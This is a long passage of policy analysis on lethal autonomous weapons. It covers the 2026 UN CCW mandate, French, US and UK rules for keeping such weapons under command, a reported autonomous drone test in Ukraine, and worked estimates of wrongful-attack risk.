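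In the early hours of 21 November, the conference parties agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument", work the expert group will do in 2027 and 2028. An AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), quotes the conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, as saying that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". According to Jurist, states put off the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished, and the group is to recommend one.

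Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and the Red Cross regretted that it did not clearly provide for negotiating a binding treaty. Both are right about the wording, but a group elaborating an instrument will probably debate the text in much the same way as a group negotiating one. It matters more that the instrument's legal force is undecided. The same consensus rule will apply to that choice in 2028, so either the United States or Russia will be able to block a protocol again.

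States that want a treaty could negotiate one among themselves outside the CCW, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. South Africa and South Korea both warned in September against splitting the talks between forums. Singapore argued that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states best able to build and use such weapons stayed out. The objection is serious, but it also gives those states a reason to keep refusing. The mine treaty changed the behaviour of many armies even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty is much less certain to have that effect on software that a government can add to an ordinary drone, because outsiders can't easily detect it.

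France went into the conference between the two camps. It was not one of the seven, but with Belgium, Germany and Singapore it had circulated a paper on the options for future work. In the September debate transcribed by the United Nations, its delegate said that a new mandate "could be a mandate for negotiations" and that France would also work towards a different one if that could win consensus. He praised the experts' text for combining prohibitions with regulations, but said it still lacked, among other things, legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. The December draft had contained such a limit, which matters to France because its Defence Ethics Committee defines the weapons it rejects partly by their ability to change their own rules.

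## Where France divides fully from partially autonomous weapons

The Defence Ethics Committee rejects fully autonomous weapons and accepts partially autonomous ones. Central to this distinction is a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters, which France found the September text failed to limit. The committee defines a fully autonomous weapon as a lethal system programmed so that it can change its own rules of operation, particularly those on engaging targets, beyond a set framework, and can compute and carry out actions without any assessment of the situation by human command. With a partially autonomous weapon, command first assesses the situation and then takes responsibility for assigning the weapon tasks, such as identifying and engaging targets, within limits of time and space and under set conditions. The weapon must also have safeguards, or a design, that prevent failures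 and misuse and keep commanders from giving up situation assessment and reporting.

The definitions therefore depend on whether the weapon can change its own rules beyond the framework and whether command has assessed the situation. The two are usually linked, because if a munition rewrites its mission in flight, the commander has assessed only the old mission. But a careless commander can launch an ordinary loitering munition into a valley he knows nothing about. He has misused the munition, but it is still only partially autonomous because it can't change its rules.

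Neither definition depends on whether a human approves each target or whether anyone can stop the attack, which is what most critics of autonomous weapons care about.

### Applying the definitions

The committee classes a sea mine as automated, not even partially autonomous, although it can sink a ship years after it was laid, without anyone's approval. The committee's reason is that a mine is a simple mechanism with one main sensor and one main reaction. Jeangène Vilmer (2021), a member of the committee, explains in *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* that an automated system always reacts in the same way to the same stimulus, while an autonomous one can learn and adjust. He adds that mines don't need to adapt because their environment does not change. This is doubtful, since a naval route in wartime may be a fishing ground two years later. Separate treaties regulate mines,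 but the French scheme excludes one of the least discriminating weapons from the guidelines because its mechanism is simple. It is also unclear how complex a mine can be and still count as automated. The American CAPTOR mine, a Cold War design, listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and released a homing torpedo.

The Phalanx gun is a less difficult case. It can't change its rules, and a captain can assess the situation before switching it to automatic. French sources disagree only about the label. The committee discusses Phalanx when it covers accidents with partially autonomous weapons, whereas Jeangène Vilmer counts some air defences as merely automated. The label hardly matters for a warship in mid-ocean, but it matters more for the land version that protects bases from rockets, because civilian aircraft may share the airspace and the guidelines would require command to set limits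 for each mission.

Jeangène Vilmer suggests that loitering munitions such as the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2 could count as partially autonomous. So could the munition that hunts rocket launchers in a valley for two hours with no operator, if command has set limits that it can't exceed. French politicians sometimes describe the category more strictly. Pribetich, in his 2026 report to the National Assembly, writes that such weapons leave the final decision to engage to a human. The committee's definition doesn't require this and allows command to assign engagement to the weapon. A deputy who relied on Pribetich's description would think France had renounced far more than it has.

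Outsiders may be unable to tell which kind of weapon they are looking at. In March 2020, a Turkish loitering munition may have attacked retreating fighters in Libya without an operator's approval. Moudden (2026), in *Tuer sans décider*, recounts that UN experts described a weapon programmed to attack without a data link, while the manufacturer denied that it chooses its own targets. The public evidence can't settle the matter, he writes. He points out that the munition looks the same in autonomous and manual use, because only a few lines of software differ. The French distinction has the same problem, since a fully autonomous munition and a partially autonomous one may differ only in whether the software can redraw the boundary of the mission area.

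Swarms are harder to classify. Suppose a commander sends ten drones against three radars, the enemy shoots one drone down, and the others redistribute the radars among themselves. The swarm remains partially autonomous because only the division of labour has changed. If it finds a headquarters that is not on its target list and diverts two drones to attack it, it has left its framework. But if it sends all nine remaining drones to a radar beside a village, each drone is still attacking a permitted target in a permitted area, though nine warheads endanger the village far more than the three or so the commander had in mind. The swarm has not changed any rule unless the framework also limited the number of drones per target.

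The definitions work worst for a weapon that learns during its mission. The committee accepts that partially autonomous weapons may carry learning software that can change their own rules, or another weapon's, during a mission. This resembles the committee's definition of a fully autonomous weapon, so the difference must be whether the change goes beyond the framework. Suppose a munition hunting radars learns that the enemy hides them under camouflage nets, and begins to treat any netted shape as a radar. It still obeys every written limit, including its target list, area and hours, but it now attacks things the commander never meant to hit, such as haystacks covered with nets.

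The committee knows of this danger and suggests using machine learning only offline, but in its guideline it asks only that the conditions for learning during a mission be clear. In a stricter summary, Jeangène Vilmer says weapons should not use what they learn in a mission to program new tasks without human involvement. Even his version does not cover the haystacks, because attacking radars is not a new task.

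### The Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported that a test in Ukraine two years earlier had used drones set to destroy anything in a given area. Its source was the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the interview, *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), ten quadcopters flew to the front in an autonomous "Terminator mode", with no operator link or video. "Everything it sees will be killed", Kokhanovskyy said. Human-piloted drones later inspected the area, and the victims were said to include "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The report treated the attack as a one-off test.

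The best estimate of the test's date is mid-2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) gives that date and places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* also says "about two years ago" but places it during the Ukrainian counteroffensive, which would suggest 2023.

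All these accounts come from one man who makes drones, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed what he said. *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026), from the German broadcaster ntv, presents it as a manufacturer's claim. Even if he is right about the launch, nobody watched the attack. The claim that these drones killed the soldiers is inferred from later observations by other drones, on a battlefield where artillery and piloted drones were also killing people. The story is plausible, but the headlines overstate how certain the deaths are.

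Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an attack, according to Small Wars Journal, although officials at Kokhanovskyy's press event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. The Ukrainian military expert Roman Svitan told Komersant Ukrainian that "Terminator" is software that takes over when a drone loses its link far beyond friendly lines and doesn't have enough battery to return. If so, enemy jamming might lead to an autonomous attack when the commander had planned on direct control. In the test, however, somebody deliberately chose the autonomous mode before launch.

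The drones were probably not "fully autonomous" in the French sense, although most reports called them that. Nothing in Kokhanovskyy's account suggests that they changed their own rules. Somebody assigned them an area and set them to attack whatever they found there, and they did. We don't know whether command had assessed the situation, because he does not say who ordered the test or what they knew about the people in the area.

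The drones don't fit the definition of a partially autonomous weapon well either, so they seem to fall between the two definitions. A French employment framework has to specify the target, and "everything" is barely a specification. The drones also sent nothing back, so they had no evident safeguard for the commander's duty to report.

### The case for permitting partially autonomous weapons

The Defence Ethics Committee groups the benefits of partially autonomous weapons under "5 Ps": performance, pertinence, precision, protection and permanence. Performance mostly means speed and numbers. The committee expects missiles flying at more than five times the speed of sound to be mature by 2030, and one of them would cover 50 kilometres in about half a minute. It also worries about saturation attacks, in which an enemy, possibly a terrorist group, overwhelms a base's defenders with a swarm of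 small armed drones.

Pertinence here means coping with the "data deluge" from modern sensors and getting through dense enemy defences. Precision could improve because software can take more factors into account and does not tire. Machines could protect soldiers by clearing roadside bombs or working in contaminated areas. They also offer permanence because they can watch an area for longer than a crew can.

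These benefits don't all support letting a weapon select and attack targets. Software can sort the data and leave the attack to an officer, and a robot that clears bombs needs no authority to kill anyone. Crews working in shifts can keep a remotely piloted drone over an area for days. The argument for autonomy is strongest for defence against fast or massed attacks, because humans can't approve each shot in time and the targets are mostly missiles and drones. Jamming is also a good argument, because a remotely piloted weapon may not work at all behind enemy lines. But that argument also applies to attacks on people in places nobody can see, where mistakes are much more dangerous.

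The committee also admits that leaders who risk none of their own soldiers may be tempted to use these weapons when force is not fully justified.

French officials also fear falling behind. De Ganay and Gouttefarde (2020), in *Rapport d'information sur les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes*, warn that France could repeat its earlier delay in adopting aerial drones if the debate on killer robots disrupts military AI in general. Moudden describes how each state adopts more autonomy because it fears that its rivals will, until they all reach a level of autonomy that none of them chose. The fear of falling behind is a good reason to do research and build defences, but a poor guide to where the line should be. If an enemy fielded fully autonomous weapons successfully, the same fear would support buying those too.

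### Wider and narrower definitions

De Ganay and Gouttefarde, both members of the National Assembly, held about thirty hearings over seven months. Some witnesses told them that lethal autonomous weapons already existed, others that they never could exist, and others that they did not exist yet but might before long. The two deputies agreed with the last group. But the definition they adopted, which the Defence Ethics Committee quotes, covers any weapon that can choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment. Read literally, it includes the loitering munition in the valley and perhaps Phalanx, so such weapons did exist in 2020. The deputies seem to have had a narrower idea in mind, since elsewhere they describe autonomy as a system's ability to assign itself a mission.

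China's definition is narrow in another way. In a 2018 working paper for the UN talks, China listed five characteristics of these weapons: they are lethal, no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill regardless of conditions and targets, and they learn from their surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to qualify, a working off-switch is enough to exempt it. The French definition is broader here, because France rejects a weapon that can rewrite its mission even if a crew could switch it off. The Chinese list also adds little to existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate attacks. The Ukrainian drones fit the Chinese definition more closely than the French one. By Kokhanovskyy's account, they had every characteristic on China's list except, as far as anyone knows, the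 ability to learn.

Pribetich would look at three things together: whether the weapon selects and engages a target without a human appraising the situation at the relevant moment, whether its real-time analysis makes it unpredictable, and whether anyone can still trace the decision. The Ukrainian drones, which left no video from which to trace the decision, would probably count as fully autonomous. Phalanx is less clear, because he does not say whether "the relevant moment" is when the captain switches the gun on or when it fires.

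The resolution he sponsored started from a broad definition that the UN experts had drafted. On 17 June 2026, a week after the New Scientist report, the Assembly's European affairs committee adopted an amendment by Constance Le Grip, a deputy from the presidential party, exempting partially autonomous weapons "under human control". She argued that the definition would otherwise cover equipment that French forces already use or are developing, such as missile defences and targeting aids. Pribetich supported her and gave a guided missile as an example of an exempt weapon. But the Defence Ethics Committee's 2021 opinion did not cover remotely operated weapons or decision-support systems, so the deputies were applying the term "partially autonomous" to equipment that the committee had never classed that way.

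They also rejected Le Grip's proposal to replace "effective" human control with "appropriate" control elsewhere in the resolution. Pribetich explained that control is effective when a person understands the system, can detect its errors, and has the time and power to stop it. If the exemption requires such control, it does not cover the munition that nobody can recall, although the 2021 opinion would allow it.

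### A ban on weapons nobody wants?

The obvious objection to the French line is that it forbids only weapons no army would buy, and French sources support this objection. De Ganay and Gouttefarde report that fully autonomous weapons are of no interest to armed forces for now, and that no army wants "Rambo or Terminator" in its ranks. Jeangène Vilmer agrees that nobody wants them, because a weapon that sets its own rules would be too unpredictable to be useful. Nearly all the weapons campaigners call autonomous remain lawful under the French scheme, subject to guidelines that do not bind the government.

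Jeangène Vilmer calls this a legitimate concern. He replies that the committee meant only to show that autonomy comes in degrees and to direct attention to the weapons that armies may really use, not to legitimise partially autonomous weapons. Whether those weapons are acceptable, he says, depends on further conditions. The reply describes the opinion fairly, but it implies that France's headline promise to refuse "killer robots" decides very little, and that a weapon's acceptability depends mostly on those further conditions.

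A ban on unwanted weapons can still be useful if armies may want them later. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had widely adopted them. The committee concedes that overriding a weapon's specifications might sometimes bring an advantage that command would accept, which suggests that demand could appear. This concession weakens the claim that nobody wants such weapons, but it also seems to weaken the ban, because it is unclear what France has refused if a commander may accept a departure from those specifications.

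The answer depends on who overrides the limits. If a colonel sees an opportunity and orders new limits, he has set a new framework, and the weapon is still only carrying out tasks. If the weapon overrides its own limits, it was fully autonomous, even if the colonel approves of the result afterwards. The committee's wording does not separate these cases, but its next sentence shows why it raised the matter. Because commanders may be tempted, the line must rest on safeguards rather than on their restraint.

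A person can write a program that alters its own limits without knowing what the new limits will be. So although a human must have programmed a machine to modify its own programming, the French definition doesn't contain the contradiction that some experts see in it. To apply the French test, an engineer only needs to find out whether the software can alter the mission's limits. This is practical for the boundary and the time limit, which a designer can store where the flight software can't change them. It is much harder for the target category, because a learning system has no separate entry that defines a radar.

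The most serious criticism comes from Pribetich, who finds the French criterion too formal and easy to get around, because states could build weapons just below the threshold and quickly move them above it in wartime. He compares this, with reservations, to countries that stay just short of a nuclear weapon. Crossing the threshold is much easier with software than with uranium, since an update could make a partially autonomous munition fully autonomous without any visible change.

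The Defence Ethics Committee partly anticipated this criticism in its fifth principle, which requires the distinction to rest on technical and organisational safeguards, such as protective devices, certification and limits built into the design, as well as on people using the weapon properly. Suppose two munitions have the same orders to stay inside a marked area. The first can't alter the boundary, while the second could but is instructed not to. On this principle only the first is partially autonomous, however disciplined the second's users are. A government therefore can't meet the French standard just by promising to use a weapon properly, though an update that unlocks the boundary would still get around it.

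The principle also gives the committee a reason to reject the drones near Chasiv Yar. They may never have changed a rule, but nothing evident in their design protected the commander's duty to report. The committee does not say what France should do with a weapon that fits neither definition. The sensible reading is that French forces may not use it, because the committee accepted autonomy in critical functions only with those safeguards.

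## Design and operating rules that keep a weapon under command

The Defence Ethics Committee accepts partially autonomous weapons only if the armed forces can guarantee their correct use. It groups the guarantees under "5 Cs": command, risk control, compliance with the law, competence (training for everyone from soldiers to ministers) and confidence in the technology. The committee turns these into 25 guidelines, eight of which matter most for keeping a particular weapon under command. Guidelines 5 to 9 limit what the weapon may do during a mission, and guidelines 16 to 18 cover how the ministry specifies, tests and equips it beforehand.

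### The limits of one mission

Most of the other rules depend on guideline 6. Command must write an employment framework for every mission, and the weapon "should never have the capacity to depart from it" unless the chain of command intervenes. Because the rule limits the weapon's capacity, it again requires a technical safeguard and not just an order. Suppose a captain sends a munition to find a rocket launcher in a valley. An engineer can design the munition to stay unarmed until he has entered a target, an area, a time limit and the other constraints, but she cannot make him choose them carefully. He could enter "all vehicles" and still meet the requirement to name a target, since the guideline does not specify how narrow a target has to be.

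Under guideline 5, only the chain of command may cancel a mission in progress or change its targets, and command must evaluate the consequences of the weapon's lethal actions. The committee does not specify whether this evaluation comes before or after an attack. Command needs to do both, because it sets the limits from an estimate made beforehand and can check that estimate only by inspecting the results afterwards.

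For designers, guideline 5 is largely about which commands each operator can enter. If an operator notices an enemy headquarters near the launcher, his console should not let him add it to the target list unless he has the authority to add targets. Cancelling an attack should be much easier. Before the mission starts, command should delegate the power to cancel to everyone with a console, so that a private who sees children on the road can stop the attack without a colonel's approval.

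In an emergency, Guideline 7 requires that the chain of command receive an alert and explicitly validate any new framework, so silence does not count as approval. This rules out a munition that proposes a new search area and flies there unless someone objects within thirty seconds. Validation will sometimes be too slow. A commander can save some time, but only in emergencies that someone anticipated, by validating several frameworks in advance (perhaps one for when the road is closed to civilians and another for when it is open) and then sending a short message to switch between them.

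Guideline 8 forbids one weapon to give another a mission outside the initial framework without prior validation. The obvious way to enforce this is to have each drone check every incoming task, whatever its source, against its own stored copy of the framework. The check also helps against hacking. The committee warns that an attacker could take control of a weapon and change its targeting functions. In a swarm without such checks, one hacked drone could redirect all the others.

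For learning during a mission, guideline 9 calls only for clear conditions. The committee worries about the risk of a strange attack and about keeping track of what the army owns. Suppose a brigade receives 100 reusable drones with identical software. After a month of learning on different missions, they may behave in 100 slightly different ways, so the factory's test results would no longer describe any of them exactly. The soldiers' training may also be out of date.

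### From the first specification to the legal review

Guideline 16 calls for an analysis of a weapon's risks, functions and values from the time the armed forces begin to specify what they need. This analysis also covers off-the-shelf devices and software. It has to start early because some decisions are nearly impossible to reverse. For example, if the army orders a munition without a radio receiver, engineers can't add a recall function a month before delivery.

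The committee appends a list of questions for this stage. How late should command be able to cancel the attack? What should the system do if it can't identify the target with confidence, or loses contact with its operators? Does any learning continue during missions? Unlike most ethical principles for AI, the answers are specifications that engineers can build to and testers can check.

Guideline 18 concerns qualification, the formal process of showing that equipment meets its specification. Qualification should make it possible to control the use of force and investigate incidents, so the weapon needs to record what it did. The committee suggests testing a function most extensively when its impact is high and people do not supervise it closely. For example, a munition's target recognition needs far more testing than its battery gauge.

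The same guideline distinguishes a weapon's mission from its "field of employment". Command may send a munition tested in open desert to a different valley in the same desert, but the army must go through a regulated technical and operational process before using it over a city. The other guidelines mostly protect a commander's authority from the machine. This one limits the commander, because a general with the authority to order an attack on the city may still have no basis for believing that the software will work there.

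Legal review provides a separate check. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". France conducts this review during preparation, production and operational use. According to the Defence Ethics Committee, it repeats the review when an innovation changes the weapon's functions enough to cast doubt on the earlier legal opinion. The committee also wants a complete review whenever developers add autonomy to a lethal weapon, especially in identifying targets or opening fire. This helps explain why France complained in September 2026 that the UN text did not provide for legal reviews of modified weapons.

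Article 36 has well-known weaknesses. States review their own weapons, and the treaty does not require them to publish the results. A review also can't approve individual attacks. A munition that attacks anything with a certain radar outline may be lawful over the open sea but indiscriminate over a port full of ferries. To be useful, a review of an autonomous weapon therefore has to include the conditions under which the weapon is lawful, such as the kind of terrain and the amount of civilian traffic. The captain who writes the employment framework needs to know those conditions, or he may break them unknowingly.

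### Ways to intervene

Guideline 17 requires mechanisms that keep the weapon's use under human control, including emergency deactivation "if necessary". The committee accepts that control may consist of supervising high-level goals rather than watching each action, but then soldiers need enough information to predict what the system will do next. Whether they use that information well is a separate problem. For cases where someone has to take over, the committee lists five possible means:

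- self-destruction if the machine loses contact with command, adapted to its speed and surroundings
- constant communication between machine and command
- tracking the position of every machine in the system
- a device that aborts the manoeuvre or sends the machine home
- organisational methods, such as confirming an order by two different means

Tracking weapons may prevent more accidents than off-switches, though it gets less attention. The committee points out that armed forces still search for old underwater mines and dig up shells from the world wars because nobody recorded where they were. A loitering munition that crashes in a field without exploding creates the same danger for people who farm there.

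Requiring confirmation by two means protects against forged or mistaken orders. This makes more sense for attack orders than for cancellations, because a false attack order may kill people, while a false cancellation normally wastes a munition. Defensive weapons are the exception, because an enemy could switch off a base's guns with one forged message instead of having to overwhelm them.

### The American directive

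The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and also sets more specific rules. A weapon must complete its attacks within a period, an area and other limits consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must stop the attack or obtain further input from the operator. These rules are similar to French guideline 6, but the directive does not require a separate employment framework for each mission.

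The US Department of Defense also requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, including an analysis of unexpected behaviour. Operators must have an interface that is easy to understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Before the armed forces field a weapon, its developers must show that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Later changes need further testing to confirm that they have not weakened critical safety features. A weapon that learns during a mission would be hard to reconcile with this rule, because nobody can retest it between attacks.

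In the United States, certain autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, sign both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows human judgement, keeps to its limits and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. The French rule on changing the field of employment has much the same purpose, but the American rule is clearer about what counts as a change.

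This review does not apply to "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, such as a particular tank formation. It also does not apply to supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against urgent or massed attacks, provided that they fire at equipment and not at people. The directive as a whole excludes mines and cyber weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

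Neither the original 2012 version of the directive nor the 2023 version bans autonomous weapons or requires a human in the loop. Journalists and officials often overstate what the directive contains. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, corrected the belief that the 2012 version included either rule.

It is hard to tell whether the senior review has ever blocked a weapon. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that in March 2019, more than six years after the directive was first issued, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. The prospect of review may have discouraged developers from proposing such weapons, or the exemptions may have covered everything they wanted to build. After the 2023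 revision, an official said the process had started but was reluctant to discuss it because it was classified. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and few waivers, and objected that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has taken an active part in American drone strikes.

President Trump ordered an update to the directive in June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also requires a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the yearly review puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The update does not appear to be public yet, so the newest public version seems to be the January 2023 revision, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed as the latest in March.

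The memorandum is surprisingly close to the French position in places. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command", which it defines as a succession of individuals, and this excludes software. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action. But it also blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, a phrase that could well include a review by three senior officials.

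Experts disagree about how much of the directive needs rewriting. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the existing definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". CSIS would go further and treat the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This could bring some decision-support software under the directive. A target list drawn up by software would then need testing as part of the weapon, even if a human triggers the strike.

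### The British directive

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, contains Britain's main rules for all military AI, from logistics software to weapons. In it, "must" marks a compulsory requirement, and "should" marks good practice that staff are to follow as far as possible. The policy is based on "meaningful human control", exercised through the "context-appropriate human involvement" that Britain has promoted since 2022.

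The ministry declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because it thinks compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. It concedes that some concept might be impossible to deliver responsibly, but thinks it much more likely that developers could make any given concept acceptable. The French committee instead starts with a category of weapon that it says France should refuse regardless of what developers promise.

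The British approach suits weapons whose danger depends mainly on where and how an army uses them, which is true of most loitering munitions. Its disadvantage is that a team with a bad idea can always be told to keep improving it instead of being told to stop. The cover note describes the document as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools are still in development. Teams that can't yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. This is sensible for software that orders spare parts but worrying for a weapon, although Britain's other safety and legal rules still apply.

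Under JSP 936, each major defence organisation has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, according to the UK Defence Journal. An investigator would therefore know whom to ask about a weapon's ethical risk assessment, though this officer does not command the unit that fires the weapon. The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026.

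### How likely is a mistaken attack?

All these rules leave commanders to choose the numbers. Suppose the captain's munition searches 10 square kilometres of the valley for half an hour. Two civilian vehicles per square kilometre come into its view every hour, and its software misidentifies 2 per cent of them as rocket launchers. These figures are invented, but the method applies to real ones.

The munition will encounter 2 × 10 × 0.5 = 10 civilian vehicles. The expected number of wrongful attacks per mission is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, an average of one every five missions. If the errors are independent, the chance that the software gets all ten vehicles right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent, so the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 18 per cent.

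If the captain doubles both the area and the time, the munition encounters 40 civilian vehicles. The expected number of wrongful attacks rises to 0.8, and the chance of at least one is about 55 per cent.

| Area and time | Error rate | Civilian vehicles encountered | Expected wrongful attacks | Chance of at least one | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sq km, 30 minutes | 2% | 10 | 0.2 | 18% | 2% |
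| 20 sq km, 30 minutes | 2% | 20 | 0.4 | 33% | 6% |
| 20 sq km, 60 minutes | 2% | 40 | 0.8 | 55% | 19% |
| 10 sq km, 30 minutes | 6% | 10 | 0.6 | 46% | 12% |

The expected number of encounters with civilians is proportional to the mission's area multiplied by its duration, so a captain who doubles both can expect four times as many. He can also reduce the risk by choosing when the mission takes place. If traffic at three in the morning is a tenth of the daytime level, the smaller mission meets one civilian vehicle on average and the risk falls to about 2 per cent. To achieve the same risk in daylight, engineers would have to cut the software's error rate to a tenth.

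Humanitarian law sets no percentage for acceptable risk. Whether 18 per cent is acceptable depends on how many soldiers the launcher is likely to kill and on what else could destroy it. But a captain who has seen the figure can't sincerely describe a wrongful attack as unforeseeable.

States often also propose a cap on the number of munitions or attacks. If the captain may use only one munition, and it explodes when it attacks, there can be only one wrongful attack. In the larger mission this reduces the expected number of wrongful attacks from 0.8 to 0.55. The chance of at least one wrongful attack remains 55 per cent, unless the munition finds a real launcher first or runs out of fuel early. In the smaller mission the cap makes hardly any difference, since a second mistake was already unlikely. The cap does help if extra munitions would have searched the same ground again, because each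 look at a civilian vehicle is another chance to misidentify it.

Caps are much more valuable when errors are not independent. If the 2 per cent rate comes entirely from one model of milk tanker, which the software always mistakes for a launcher, most missions will meet no such tanker, and the chance of any wrongful attack on a given day may be well below 18 per cent. But if ten of these tankers travel together, a swarm without a cap could attack them all, while a cap of two would spare the other eight drivers. Commanders seldom know how errors will cluster, so they have good reason to set a cap even when the average error rate looks low.

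### Control in under seven seconds

A commander has far less time in defence. The warship in the earlier example had 50 seconds, but a base that detects the same missile 2 kilometres away, closing at 300 metres per second, has 6.7 seconds before impact.

The crew can't use all the time before the missile hits. Suppose the radar needs 2 seconds to confirm the object is real, and the gun has to destroy the missile at least 500 metres away so that the fragments miss the base. The missile covers those last 500 metres in 1.7 seconds. This leaves 3 seconds for an officer to notice the alarm, make sure the object is not a friendly aircraft and decide. That is enough time to press a button, but hardly enough to check anything.

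Like the warship's officer, he therefore has to exercise control before he switches the gun to automatic. He can block the gun from firing in the directions in which civilian aircraft fly, set the height, speed and course that count as a threat, and decide when automatic fire must end. He can also ask the nearby airport to hold its flights. A propeller drone attacking from the same distance at 50 metres per second would leave him 40 seconds to respond, so he might allow automatic fire only against faster objects and require approval for slower ones. That speed limit alone would not protect an airliner, which cruises at about 250 metres per second.

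The US exemption for defensive systems depends on supervision by an operator, which the Department of Defense defines as being able to stop the weapon "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". An operator with 3 seconds to react may prevent a second burst but probably not the first. If the first burst could bring down an airliner, supervision comes too late, and the passengers' safety depends on the limits an officer set beforehand.

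### When one safeguard weakens another

A constant radio link lets command recall a weapon, but an enemy can jam the link, and a drone that keeps transmitting its video and position is easier to find. French joint doctrine, which the Defence Ethics Committee reprints, allows a semi-autonomous system to break contact deliberately for stealth. If the system loses contact by accident, it must keep strictly to the last framework it received from command, which may include an order to return or wait, so authority does not pass to the machine.

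A drone that receives but does not transmit is a partial solution, since command can still cancel the attack without revealing where the drone is. But the enemy may jam the cancellation. The operator also can't see the target through the drone, so he would have to rely on other sources to decide whether to cancel, such as a patrol that reports refugees entering the target area. Command also loses the tracking and records that investigators would need.

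Tight limits make a weapon easier to control but less useful. A launcher driving straight out from the centre of a circular area of 10 square kilometres at 60 kilometres an hour will leave it in less than two minutes. Doubling the area would give the munition only about 45 seconds more to catch the launcher, and would double the number of civilian vehicles it encounters. Against a moving target, the captain would do better to keep the area small and make sure that someone can validate a new one quickly.

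Engineers face a similar choice when they decide how certain the software must be before it attacks. A stricter setting spares more civilian vehicles but misses more launchers, which then keep firing at the captain's troops. The US Department of Defense's directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and adds that this does not mean eliminating risk "by never engaging targets". An army that had to eliminate all risk could not use a weapon at all, but the directive does not specify what level is acceptable.

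The error rate itself may be wrong, and so would every calculation based on it. If the software misidentifies 6 per cent of civilian vehicles in combat instead of the 2 per cent measured in tests, the risk in the captain's smaller mission rises from 18 to 46 per cent. That is nearly the risk of the mission with twice the area and twice the time, even though he kept to his tight limits.

Testers would have to present a system with about 150 civilian vehicles, and see no mistakes, to be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate was below 2 per cent. That result would apply only to vehicles and conditions like those in the test. The US directive rightly counts jamming, decoys and other enemy countermeasures as causes of failure, but testers can't test a system against countermeasures that the enemy has not yet developed.

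The gap between tests and combat is probably widest on the ground. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former platoon leader in the US Army Rangers, thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little that software could mistake for a target. He rejects them for close ground combat, where burnt-out vehicles, rubble, camouflage and frightened civilians make it hard to recognise anything.

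Ramos's own experience complicates the argument. In Afghanistan in 2009, his snipers, his machine-gun team and intercepted radio messages all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He authorised his men to fire, they fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concludes that software should inform such decisions but never make them, though he grants that a system that flagged contradictions might have helped him. His account is good evidence that even careful observers make mistakes in close combat, but it doesn't show that a machine would do worse. That would require comparing human and machine error rates in the same kind of fighting.

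Armed forces can at least correct their estimates as they go. Under the committee's guideline 14, they should report what they learn in operations to commanders, engineers and lawyers. If the captain's unit reports three near misses in its first ten missions, the army should stop relying on the tested error rate without waiting for a death. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft US defence bill would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and require weapons to record their target selection. It would also require ways to stop an attack or take manual control. The bill would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that these weapons work against adversaries who adapt, but the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds in its latest budget request.

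## Whether human approval amounts to control: evidence from operators and AI targeting

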